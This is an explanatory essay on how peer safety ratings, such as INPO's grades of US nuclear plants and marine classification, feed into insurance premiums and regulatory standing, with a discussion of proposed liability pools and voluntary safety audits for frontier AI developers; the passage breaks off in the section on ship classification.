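# Linking peer safety ratings to liability premiums and regulatory standing

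## Liability pools, insurers and safety raters

A peer safety rating is a grade of one operator's safety practice, given wholly or partly by people from other operators in the same industry. The best-known case comes from US nuclear power. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, US reactor operators began to inspect and grade each other's plants confidentially. Those grades came to affect what an insurer charged and, to a disputed extent, how the federal regulator behaved. Shipping has an older, related arrangement in which private societies inspect vessels and insurers rely on the results.

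Both cases now interest people who work on artificial intelligence. A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and a bad enough accident with one could cost more than its developer can pay. Several writers have therefore proposed that the developers help cover each other's losses, as nuclear operators do. A safety rating is an obvious basis for deciding how much each company pays in, provided that the rating tracks the risk and the companies cannot manipulate it.

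### How companies pay for accidents

Liability is the legal duty to compensate other people for harm. A company that buys liability insurance pays an insurer a premium, usually every year, and the insurer pays claims against the company up to a fixed limit. The company must pay anything above that limit itself. Insurance works best when the insurer has many customers whose accidents are unlikely to happen together, and a long record of past losses to help estimate future ones. Car insurers have both, but nuclear insurers had neither. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the US nuclear regulator, lists the obstacles as potentially catastrophic losses, poor predictability, very few reactors over which to spread the risk, and little premium income.

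An insured company has less reason to prevent accidents because it no longer bears their full cost, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter this by charging risky customers more, inspecting them, or refusing to cover them. Yet an uninsured company also has a weak incentive, because it cannot lose more than it owns. A firm worth $10 billion that might cause $100 billion of damage has no financial reason to worry about the last $90 billion. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues for compulsory insurance of AI developers partly for this reason, since a premium replaces a very uncertain cost after a disaster with a certain cost before it.

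A pool is any fund or mutual insurer through which several companies pay for losses caused by any one of them. Each member's payment into the pool is its contribution. A mutual insurer belongs to its customers, who are its members. They can receive some of the surplus when premiums exceed losses, and may have to make up the difference when losses exceed premiums.

A liability pool can collect money from its members in advance or demand it from all of them after an accident. The second method, called a retrospective assessment, costs members nothing in years without an accident and ties up no capital, but they must still be solvent when the pool demands payment. According to AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' finances, the nuclear industry's own property insurer can demand ten times a member's annual premium after heavy losses, a power it has never used. To make sure members could pay,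 it requires each one to hold an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral.

Sharing losses gives companies a reason to monitor each other's safety. If ten companies agree to split any loss equally and one of them causes $1 billion of damage, each of the other nine pays $100 million for an accident it had no part in. Each would have spent a good deal to prevent it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) applies this argument to AI. Firms that bear part of the cost of their peers' catastrophes would gain a direct stake in the whole industry's safety and a financial reason to share alignment tools, which are techniques for making AI systems behave as intended.

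An equal split also weakens each member's reason to look after its own plant, because the company at fault pays the same $100 million as the others, a tenth of what it would have paid alone. Members also have difficulty finding out how careful the others are. Inspection is expensive, the inspected company has secrets to protect, and whoever pays for the inspection shares the benefit with everyone else in the pool. A common remedy is a rater, a body that organises the assessments for all members and issues the ratings. If contributions then vary with the ratings, a careless member pays for some of its carelessness before anything goes wrong.

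### The nuclear bodies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Reactor operators founded their own industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979 in response to the Three Mile Island accident. INPO sends teams to inspect plants and shares good practice among them.

Two insurers cover different losses from an accident. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the reactor operators, covers damage at the plant and the cost of lost power while a plant is shut. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an association of ordinary insurance companies that share the nuclear risk, covers harm to the public. The insurance trade also calls ANI's arrangement a pool, but the reactor operators are its customers, not its members.

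Three Mile Island shows why the division matters, because cleaning up the reactor cost far more than settling claims from outside the plant. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* records that the families returned several thousand dollars unspent. Liability insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs by the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The cleanup took about 12 years and cost some $973 million, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. After the accident the NRC began to require insurance for cleanup costs, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion for each site. NEIL is the only company that sells this insurance.

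### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

Harm to the public falls under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957. The Act caps what the industry can owe for one nuclear accident and ensures that money is available up to that cap. At first, the government provided most of this money. Private insurers could offer $60 million, and the government promised another $500 million. Starting in 1975, Congress gradually replaced the government's promise with a promise by reactor operators to help pay for each other's accidents. Each new reactor added another contribution. In November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, the private money passed $560 million and the federal guarantee for large reactors in effect lapsed.

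The present figures come from the NRC's statement of July 2025. The total for one accident is a little over $16 billion.

| Layer | Who pays | When | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | ANI, out of annual premiums from plant owners | From the start of the claims | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective assessment | Owners of all 95 reactors in the plan | After the accident, if damage exceeds $500 million | Up to about $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in all |
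| Surcharge | The same owners | If a court finds that claims may exceed the two layers above | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, about $750 million in all |
| Beyond the cap | Whoever Congress decides | If the money runs out | No fixed sum |

If an accident did $5 billion of damage, ANI would pay the first $500 million. The remaining $4.5 billion, split among 95 reactors, comes to about $47 million each, so a company with ten reactors would owe about $470 million, even if the accident happened at another company's plant. By contrast, the ordinary annual premium for a site with one reactor averaged about $1.1 million in 2025, less than a hundredth of the most its owner could owe after an accident at another company's plant.

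The statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, calls the second layer an "industry retrospective rating plan". "Rating" here refers to setting an insurance price, not to grading safety. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the charge as falling equally on every reactor of 100 megawatts or more, so the best-run plant would owe as much as the worst. This layer is by far the largest sum in the system, and it gives operators a strong reason to care about each other's conduct but no way to make a bad performer pay more. Safety ratings can therefore affect an operator's bill only through the insurance it buys every year.

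The cap also leaves the most severe accidents only partly covered. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion in damage, over twelve times what the American system could raise. Arceneaux and colleagues accept that an unlikely but severe accident could exceed the available funds, in which case Congress has committed to consider further relief.

### Frontier AI developers in December 2026

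No such system covers frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have made voluntary promises instead. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the US administration's official term for AI). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended.

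The accord had no timetable until December, when the companies agreed one with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates and reports that SpaceX has taken xAI's place. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work.

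This sort of auditor differs from a peer rater because the company hires it and none of the listed commitments includes a common scale on which an insurer could compare developers. Still, the audits could supply some of the evidence that a rating would need.

Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes ordinary insurers as pulling back from AI risk. Specialist insurers and start-ups are moving into the gaps, according to Trout (2026) in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout holds a fellowship at one of the new firms, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Probably neither group could cover the largest losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale filing that a catastrophic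 AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. The company's insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to lead to conflict over who pays.

Frontier developers have announced no shared liability pool, but there are proposals. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, September 2026) argues for a mutual insurer that would enforce standards and review incidents among its members. An earlier essay in Lawfare proposes making the developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the firm at fault can pay.

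An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear one. Six companies that each owed $158 million would raise less than $1 billion. To match the $15 billion of the nuclear second layer, each would have to promise $2.5 billion. A company like OpenAI could afford that, since by Basu's account it was seeking investment in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. The small membership creates harder problems, because six members would not spread the risk widely, and any engineer who knows enough to judge one developer's safety practice probably works for a direct competitor.

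### Price, eligibility and regulatory standing

A safety rating can bear on a company's fortunes in three ways, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

A peer safety rating can change the price a member pays for liability cover. The simplest method is a modifier, a number that multiplies the member's base contribution. If the base is $10 million, a member with a good rating and a modifier of 0.9 pays $9 million, while one with a poor rating and a modifier of 1.3 pays $13 million. A small mistake in the rating then causes only a small mistake in the bill. The insurer or pool sets the price and can correct it the next year.

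A rating can also decide whether a company gets insurance at all. A condition of cover is something a member must do or hold for its insurance to be valid, and missing it narrowly may have the same consequences as missing it by a lot. In nuclear power, NEIL requires its members to join INPO, the rater, as Trout notes. It does not require any particular grade. The NRC requires every plant to carry on-site property insurance, and only NEIL sells it, so an operator that left INPO would soon have trouble meeting a federal rule.

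Finally, a rating can affect a company's regulatory standing, meaning how often the regulator inspects it, how much the regulator trusts it, and what the regulator permits it to do. Lighter regulation in return for a good safety record or rating is called earned relief. For a large operator, fewer inspections or quicker permission to run a plant may be worth far more than a discount on a premium of about a million dollars. An insurer that relies on an inaccurate rating loses its own money or its members', but a regulator that does so exposes the public to a risk that nobody else may be checking.

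## How nuclear operators rate each other's plants

A peer safety rating is a grade that reflects how an operator runs its plant, not just how many accidents it has had, and that people from other operators helped decide. INPO's evaluations of US nuclear plants meet both conditions, at least in their traditional form, but regulators' inspections, hired audits and public scorecards do not.

According to the part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026) that INPO wrote, NRC inspectors check for compliance with federal standards in specific areas, while INPO's teams judge a plant more broadly against standards that often go further. A plant can therefore satisfy the NRC and still get a mediocre grade from INPO.

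In a hired audit, the company under review picks the assessor, pays the fee and sets the scope. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) describes one such audit in *Lessons Learned*. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers, reviewers surveyed its crew at the request of the rig's owner, Transocean. They found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management", though 46 percent of surveyed crew members believed that some colleagues were afraid to report dangers. An insurer could not easily use such findings to compare Transocean with its competitors.

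INPO's teams can watch a control room at work, and in return INPO keeps their findings from the public. Public scorecards come from outsiders, such as research groups or ratings firms, who can grade companies without their cooperation but then see little beyond what the companies disclose.

### An evaluation from start to finish

The oil spill commission examined INPO closely because it was considering a similar body for offshore drilling. At the time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO evaluated each site every 24 months. Each team had about 20 members. A third were INPO's permanent inspectors, and another third were employees of nuclear companies on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other plants for that one visit and, according to the commission, never from the company under inspection. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), however, lists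 evaluators from the host company alongside those from elsewhere.

An evaluation took five to six weeks. For the first two, the team analysed data that the plant had sent. It then spent two weeks on site, covering operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training. Evaluators watched control-room crews handle emergencies in a simulator and, if the timing allowed, observed a real startup, shutdown or refuelling. They also looked for weaknesses that crossed departments, such as a failure to learn from earlier mistakes. Back at INPO, the team spent a week reviewing its findings and writing the report, and perhaps another week going over it with INPO's president.

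The evaluators compare what they see with INPO's "performance objectives and criteria", which the industry helps to write. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, likens these standards to an "open book quiz" in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), presumably because the plants know in advance what the team will look for. But INPO leaves its evaluators a good deal of room for judgment, because it wants to discourage plants from treating the criteria as a checklist.

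After an evaluation, the plant had to write down how it would fix each problem, and later teams checked whether it had fixed them. Plants that performed poorly got more attention from INPO and often help from other plants. If a finding could be useful elsewhere, INPO posted it on a private website without naming the plant.

### The grade and the executives' meeting

INPO did not grade plants at first. For its 1983 meeting of chief executives, it prepared a set of indicators for each plant, including an overall assessment. INPO says it based this assessment on the plant's evaluations and the judgment of its team managers and senior management. The board then agreed that each chief executive should hear such an assessment in private after every evaluation. INPO eventually turned the assessment into a number from 1 to 5, which is therefore an expert judgment rather than a sum of points.

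The descriptions in the table come from INPO's 2007 report and the shares from the oil spill commission.

| Grade | What INPO associates with it | Share of grades, about 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellence, with strong and self-critical leaders and exceptionally reliable equipment | About 40% |
| 2 | Much the same traits, at a level below the best | 40–50% |
| 3 or 4 | Often low standards among leaders, little self-criticism, widespread equipment problems or gaps in basic skills | 10–15% |
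| 5 | A substantially reduced margin of safety | None since the late 1980s |

Between 80 and 90 percent of INPO's grades fell in the top two categories, whether because most plants were good or because INPO graded generously. The scale was therefore better at identifying the weak minority of plants than at ranking the rest.

The chief executives learn each other's grades at INPO's annual conference, usually in November. According to *Lessons Learned*, INPO's president takes only the heads of the member companies into a private room and reveals every site's grade. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. Those with low grades typically tell the others what they are doing about the causes. At a dinner for all the conference guests, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a 1. A former chief nuclear officer compared this honour to an Academy Award.

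The detailed report stays with the company that runs the plant. The heads of all the other companies hear the numerical rating, and NEIL, the industry's property insurer, may also see it. The public sees neither the report nor the rating.

The meeting puts pressure on executives who might otherwise never see a critical report. One chief executive described the effect as having "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other attendees may offer to lend the struggling company some of their staff.

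*Nuclear the example for safety culture*, from World Nuclear News, reports Ellis's testimony that INPO has also done more than embarrass companies. In its first 15 years, it persuaded some to shut plants, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular safety problems. In 1988, its criticism of the company that ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania contributed to several executives losing their jobs. A bad grade could therefore damage an executive's career whatever its effect on insurance premiums, and the career risk was probably the stronger incentive for those executives.

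### Changes since 2011

INPO still scores each station from 1 to 5, according to its January 2025 account in the national report that NRC published in May 2026. The evaluations behind the score have changed considerably.

Teams of about 18 to 25 now carry out full reviews as peer reviews under the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry founded after the Chernobyl accident. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre. In 2021 INPO introduced a smaller "continuum site visit" two years after each full review, so a full team now comes only about once every four years. The smaller visit also produces a grade. Its basic team has four members: the INPO official who follows the plant throughout the year, a specialist in organisational effectiveness, an INPO representative for the closing meeting and one "industry host peer". INPO sends a bigger team if the plant's performance calls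 for it.

Between visits, INPO relies much more on data than it used to. Since 2014 it has monitored all US plants continuously, and each monitoring official covers about six stations. Station leaders get a summary of their performance twice a quarter. INPO also forecasts how each area of a plant's work will develop over the next six months, which could help insurers because premiums cover future accidents.

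This monitoring has produced a second scale alongside the grades. INPO sorts stations by their performance and its "sustainability", meaning whether the station has the habits to keep improving. Strong stations have only routine contact with INPO. The weakest need a recovery plan with outside help, and INPO can single out some of them for "Special Focus". Jeff Place, the INPO executive in charge of its work with the industry, said in an interview that just under 70 percent of stations were in the category with the least oversight and that INPO wanted 90 percent there by 2030 (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). An insurer should be wary of that target because INPO itself decides which stations are in the category.

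### When permanent staff write the grade

INPO has about 305 permanent employees. According to its 2007 account, the overall assessment began as a judgment by its own managers rather than a vote among the visiting evaluators. It is debatable whether a grade decided this way still comes from peers.

Many of the permanent staff used to be peers. Place worked at four nuclear stations for three companies before joining INPO as a senior evaluator, and INPO matches industry salaries to attract such people. Permanent staff can know how another plant does the job today, but only a current peer has an employer that runs its own reactors and would suffer if this plant had an accident. That employer may also be a source of bias, so anyone relying on a grade has good reason to ask who took part in the evaluation.

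The grade from a full review still counts as a peer rating, since the definition requires only that peers partly give the rating. In 2011, about two-thirds of a review team worked for operating companies, and half of those had joined for that visit alone. They supplied much of the evidence, even if INPO's managers chose the grade. INPO still borrows many people from the industry and expected about 650 on short assignments in 2025.

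The small visit is harder to classify. In INPO's 2007 report, "host" evaluators came from the company under evaluation. If the term still means that, a basic team need not include anyone from another operator, unless one of INPO's three representatives is on loan from one. Its grade would then be closer to the verdict of an industry-owned inspectorate applying standards that peers helped to write. An insurer would need to know whether a 2 rests on observations by 20 people or by four, which the scale does not show.

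### Why the operators accepted it

Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that operators formed INPO because Three Mile Island convinced them that they all depended on the worst-run plants. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and Congress against every operator, including the careful ones. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews, which makes the book a better guide to the industry's motives than INPO's descriptions of itself.

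Before the accident, each company behaved like an "island unto itself", as Rees puts it in a passage that *Lessons Learned* quotes. The shared liability that Congress introduced in 1975 had not brought them together, but the sums at stake were much smaller then, and a larger shared liability might have done so. Ellis attributes their later cooperation to the accident, but also to a strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory.

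Peer ratings depend on visiting engineers understanding what they see, as well as on a shared fear of accidents. American reactors stand at fixed sites and use a small number of known designs, so someone who runs one plant can recognise good and bad practice at another. The plants' similarity also makes it more reasonable to rate them all on one scale. Offshore drilling is different. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the oil spill commission that the industry kept moving to new locations and introducing new technologies. The commission still recommended a safety institute based on INPO's principles, although it expected the details to differ.

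Ellis also lists several commercial advantages. Electricity companies served their own regions and competed less than firms in other industries. Their technology was essentially identical, and they had no secrets or intellectual property to protect from visiting engineers. As a former head of INPO, Ellis is not a neutral judge of its success, but has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard it is to copy. Other industries, including medicine and oil refining, have explored copying INPO.

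Some of these conditions have since weakened. US nuclear companies now compete in certain areas, but they still share operating experience, according to INPO's account in the NRC report. INPO expects members not to use its information for competitive advantage. They are probably not very tempted to, because they all sell the same electricity and a better way to maintain a pump is unlikely to win a competitor's customers.

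Secret designs are a more serious obstacle, because the developers of new reactors compete on the kind of knowledge an evaluator would need to see. Place told Gallier that INPO was drawing up nondisclosure agreements with some developers so that they could talk at all. INPO had hardly communicated with some of the others, many of which are developing very small reactors.

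## How a safety rating changes what an insurer charges

A good INPO grade earns a US nuclear plant cheaper insurance from NEIL for the owner's own losses. The grade is much more weakly linked to the price of liability insurance, because ANI rates plants from its own inspections.

| Loss | Who pays | Safety rating | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the plant, cleanup and lost power | NEIL | INPO's grade | Lower premiums for top-rated sites |
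| Harm to the public, up to $500 million | ANI | ANI's Engineering Rating Factor | From −20% to +30% of the premium in 1987 |
| Harm to the public above $500 million | All reactor owners, after the accident | None | None |

### NEIL and the INPO grade

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the oil spill commission's 2011 report, describes how NEIL used INPO's ratings to set premiums. NEIL could visit INPO's office at least once a year to look at the ratings, but INPO gave it no copies. NEIL then charged sites with top ratings less than sites with lower ones. The commission does not say how much less, or whether a "top" rating meant only a 1.

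The second omission matters because most plants had a 1 or a 2. If only a 1 earned the discount, the price depended on the distinction between the two best grades, where INPO's descriptions of plants differ least. NEIL would then have rewarded good plants for becoming excellent, although the few plants with a 3 or 4 were presumably the most likely to cost it money.

Twenty years earlier, NEIL seems to have had fuller access. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) lists NEIL and the member utilities as recipients of INPO's evaluation reports. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits federal agencies for Congress. Both accounts may be right. GAO was writing about the detailed reports and the commission about the numerical ratings, so NEIL may have been given the reports but only shown the ratings. INPO may also have tightened its rules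 in the meantime.

GAO lists ANI among the insurers that did not receive the reports. The list wrongly includes NEIL, but nothing in GAO's account suggests that ANI had access.

According to the commission, NEIL required a plant owner to be an active member of INPO, or else to tell NEIL promptly that it had left and show how it would obtain equivalent oversight. No owner had ever tried the alternative. If one did, the commission expected NEIL's board to discuss withdrawing its cover quickly.

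The commission describes this rule only for NEIL. Devanney, who writes about nuclear power on Substack, gives the broader, popular version, that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. That is a fair description of property insurance.

The commission concludes that utilities have a "tremendous financial incentive" to carry out INPO's recommendations. Its evidence better supports the narrower claim that they have a tremendous incentive to stay in INPO, because only the discount depends on the grade.

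### ANI's Engineering Rating Factor

According to *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987), ANI based its liability premiums partly on a reactor's size and location, including how many people lived nearby and what their property was worth. Once a reactor had run for two years, ANI also applied an Engineering Rating Factor, a modifier meant to reflect the chance of an accident. ANI based this factor on measures including radiation exposure, the plant's record with the regulator, significant events at the plant, and the integrity of the containment, the structure that should keep radioactive material from escaping.

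The factor could lower a premium by up to 20 percent or raise it by up to 30 percent. On the average premium of about $800,000, the best plant would have paid $640,000 and the worst $1.04 million, a gap of $400,000 a year.

ANI still uses the factor. Seth Breitmaier, who directs its specialty risk engineering, discussed it on *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast from the insurance broker WTW. He said a site that failed to deal with a natural hazard could get a worse factor and might then pay a higher premium. If the 1987 range still applies, premiums at the best and worst factors now differ by about $550,000, based on the NRC's average of $1.1 million for a site with one reactor.

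According to Breitmaier, ANI's engineers want to make claims less likely and to ensure that ANI can defend itself against any that are made. They examine how a site monitors its groundwater and radioactive releases, handles and ships its waste, guards against fire and prepares for emergencies. ANI also insures plants against radiation claims by contract workers, so its engineers check how the site measures workers' doses and trains them. Good dose records can help ANI defeat a lawsuit even if they don't prevent a meltdown. A plant's factor may therefore partly reflect how well ANI could defend it in court.

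An insurer's staff decide the factor, so it is not a peer safety rating. ANI does consider INPO's work when judging whether a company new to nuclear power is ready to run a plant. Breitmaier described this as one source among several, after the NRC's assessment, and did not mention a discount for a good INPO grade.

### Whether ANI and INPO agree

ANI's factor may still reflect much of what INPO knows. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that the factor correlates with NRC reports and with an INPO safety index, citing John Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022).

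These measures rely partly on the same information, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that each is reliable than if the organisations had judged the plants independently. ANI counts a plant's record with the regulator, so its factor would follow NRC reports to some extent even if ANI's engineers noticed nothing new. ANI and INPO also both count radiation exposure. Trout does not say how strong the correlations are or how many plants they cover. An index may also differ from the grade that NEIL uses.

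Gudgel's 2023 dissertation, *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, also relates liability and property premiums to measures of nuclear safety. This relationship could arise because insurers pushed plants to improve, or because plants improved for other reasons and insurers then charged less. Gudgel concludes that insurance can make companies safer, but the correlations alone support only the weaker claim that insurers notice which plants are safe.

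### How well the insurers priced accidents

Trout argues more broadly that insurers priced nuclear risk successfully. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they were in effect expecting a serious accident about once every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's best-known study, the Rasmussen report of 1975, had estimated one every 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 NRC study of actual events at reactors found that the insurers' more pessimistic figure was closer to the truth.

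An insurer's estimate of risk is hard to infer from its premium, because the premium also covers overheads, profit and a margin for error. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that administration took 60 percent of the $800,000 average premium, leaving $320,000 for claims. ANI's price schedule implied a loss of about $35 million from a serious release of radiation, so they estimated the yearly chance of such a release at about 0.9 percent per reactor, or roughly 1 in 110. If only 10 percent of the premium had been left for claims, the estimate would have been about 1 in 440. Dubin and Rothwell did not settle whether insurers thought accidents much more likely than the regulator did, the insurance was very expensive to run, or both.

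The 1-in-400 estimate also looks too high now. Among 100 reactors, it would mean a serious accident about every four years, and US power reactors have had no meltdown since Three Mile Island. If the plants became safer after the study, as they may have, the insurers were right at the time. But an insurer that overcharges for a rare accident will look prudent for decades, even if it knows little about the risk.

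Trout cites as further evidence of confidence that ANI's insurers have been keeping more of the risk and passing less to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. But the insurers have not become willing to risk much more on each site. Figures in the NRC's 2021 draft report to Congress show that the $60 million limit of 1960 was worth $518 million in 2019 dollars, while the $450 million limit of 2017 was worth $469 million.

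ANI could collect the right total from the industry while charging every plant the wrong share, so even a perfect industry-wide estimate would not show that ANI can tell a safe plant from a dangerous one. Trout makes the same distinction about cyber insurance, where steady profits are weak evidence that insurers price individual customers correctly. For nuclear plants, the main evidence on individual prices is the correlation between ANI's factor and the other ratings.

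### The payment that ignores safety

Under the formula in the NRC's 2021 draft report, an owner's share of the retrospective assessment depends on how many reactors it has, not on how safely it runs them, so neither the INPO grade nor the Engineering Rating Factor affects it.

Congress considered changing this in the mid-1980s. A bill from Senators James McClure and Alan Simpson would have let the NRC set lower payments for individual plants according to their size, location and other hazards. Dubin and Rothwell report that the bill passed the Senate's energy committee, but senators did not reconcile it with competing proposals before the session ended.

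Dubin and Rothwell modeled what a safety-based payment might achieve. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to install new emergency systems, such as computer displays of a reactor's condition, but set no common deadline. In the model, a utility chooses the most profitable date to comply. The equipment costs $17 million at first, and half of that cost falls by 10 percent a year as other companies gain experience, so a utility can save money by waiting. Installing the equipment reduces the yearly chance of an accident at the plant from 0.03 to 0.027 percent.

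Under the equal $5 million payment then in force, the utility installed the equipment after 3.81 years. Raising the payment to $65 million for everyone shortened the wait only slightly, to 3.58 years. When a utility with the equipment owed 30 percent less than the $65 million, the wait fell to 1.65 years. The same percentage discount on the $5 million payment shortened the wait by only two months.

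The discount works so much better because it also applies to accidents at other plants. If every owner pays the same amount, new equipment lowers an owner's expected bill only by making an accident at its own plant slightly less likely. If the payment depends on safety, the equipment also lowers what the owner would pay for an accident at any other plant, and a company with one reactor could have to pay for an accident at any of about a hundred others.

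These dates depend on the model's assumptions, including that utilities could not charge their customers for the payments. Doing so would have weakened the incentive. If some owners paid less, others would have to pay more, or the fund would shrink. But the direction of the result is plausible. In 1988 Congress carried out half of the experiment when it raised the maximum payment to $63 million per reactor but kept it equal for all.

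Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016), a post on an environmental law blog, objects that pooling gives operators no reason to consider the cost of hazards specific to their own plants. This is largely right about the retrospective assessment but overstated for nuclear insurance as a whole, because ANI charges more for a dangerous location or a poor safety record and NEIL charges more for a poor INPO grade.

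### Do the premiums make plants safer?

Cheaper insurance for highly rated plants will improve safety only if the rating gives the insurer information it would not otherwise have, the insurer bears the loss that the rating is supposed to predict, and the price difference is large enough to change what an operator does.

NEIL probably learns something from INPO. It also has its own engineers. Kate Fowler of WTW, who hosts the podcast, once inspected plants for NEIL, looking for property risks. But an insurer would struggle to reproduce INPO's long evaluations, particularly since many of the evaluators work for other operators.

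It is less clear that ANI would gain much from the INPO grade. If ANI's own factor already correlates strongly with the grade, that would be reassuring about the quality of ANI's inspections. But the grade would then mostly repeat what ANI knows, which would weaken the case for adding a peer rating to the price.

NEIL has a stake in the losses, although it shares some of the risk with reinsurers. One reinsurer, a pool run by ANI, takes on part of NEIL's property risk across the entire US fleet. The insurers behind ANI can therefore lose money when a reactor is wrecked, even if nobody outside the plant is hurt.

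ANI pays at most $500 million in liability claims per site, so an accident that did $15 billion of harm to the public would cost it no more in claims than one that did $500 million. Reactor owners would pay most of the difference. ANI therefore has good reason to base premiums on the chance of an accident, but little reason to distinguish a serious accident from a catastrophic one.

The weakest part of the argument is that the price difference was small. At the 7 cents per kilowatt-hour that Dubin and Rothwell assume, replacing the electricity from an 850-megawatt reactor at full power would have cost its owner about $60,000 an hour. The $400,000 gap between ANI's best and worst premiums was therefore less than the cost of replacing seven hours of output. Avoiding unplanned shutdowns would already have been a much stronger reason to run the plant well.

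Utilities would not have borne all of that gap, because they could usually add their premiums to customers' bills. ANI also refunds part of each premium ten years later if losses across the industry have been low, and in 1983 it returned 37 percent of what owners had paid in 1973. If the refunds were proportional to the original premiums, they would have reduced the gap from $400,000 to about $250,000. Breitmaier said about 75 percent of each premium still goes into the reserve that pays for these refunds. The refunds give owners a small reason to care about each other's safety, but an owner's own rating does not determine the share it gets back.

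Insurance also creates moral hazard, which weakens the incentive these modest savings provide. Trout argues that insurers make an industry safer only when their inspections, prices and conditions outweigh that hazard. In 1987, ANI covered up to $160 million of each owner's liability to the public, and its ratings changed the yearly premium by a few hundred thousand dollars. Any improvement in safety probably came more from the inspections and the losses that owners still had to bear than from these price changes.

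Those losses were large. According to Dubin and Rothwell, NEIL's insurance for lost power paid nothing for the first 26 weeks after an accident. At the price they assumed, replacing the plant's output for that long would have cost about $180 million, even if the plant normally ran at only 70 percent of capacity. State regulators could add to the losses. General Public Utilities, which owned Three Mile Island, had to arrange $412 million of credit to buy replacement power, and it could not earn a return on its undamaged reactor there until that reactor restarted in October 1985.

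NEIL's discount might be more persuasive than ANI's, depending on its size. NEIL's threat to withdraw cover is large enough to matter, because an owner without cover would break the NRC's insurance rule and could face a shutdown costing more than $1 million a day. But NEIL would find it hard to use that threat against a plant whose rating had only slipped from 2 to 3, because the owner is one of its own members and the penalty would be far out of proportion to the change in risk.

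## Ship classification and mutual insurance at sea

Like NEIL, marine insurers threaten to withdraw cover. Technical approval is a condition of a vessel's liability insurance, so a shipowner whose vessel loses approval usually loses the insurance at the same time. If approval only earned a discount, the owner would pay more but stay insured.

Classification societies are private organisations that survey ships against technical rules for their structure and machinery. They approve a ship that meets the rules by giving it "class", which they can suspend or withdraw if the owner neglects repairs. DNV in Norway, Lloyd's Register in Britain and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) are among the largest. Surveyors work for the societies, not for other shipowners, so class is not a peer safety rating, and it is closer to a pass mark than to INPO's five grades.

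The insurance comes from a protection and indemnity (P&I) club, a mutual of shipowners that covers its members' liability for harm to others, such as injured crew, damaged cargo and spilled oil. Twelve clubs belong to the International Group of P&I Clubs, through which they share their largest claims. The Group's *Sustainability Report 2022* (2022) reported that its clubs covered about 65,000 ships, which made up 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

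### From the survey to the port

A surveyor from the classification society inspects the ship about once a year, and more thoroughly every five years, looking for problems such as corrosion in the hull or faulty fire pumps. The society then confirms the ship's class, often with a list of repairs and deadlines. Once the class is confirmed, the owner can enter the ship in a P&I club, provided the club approves of the society.

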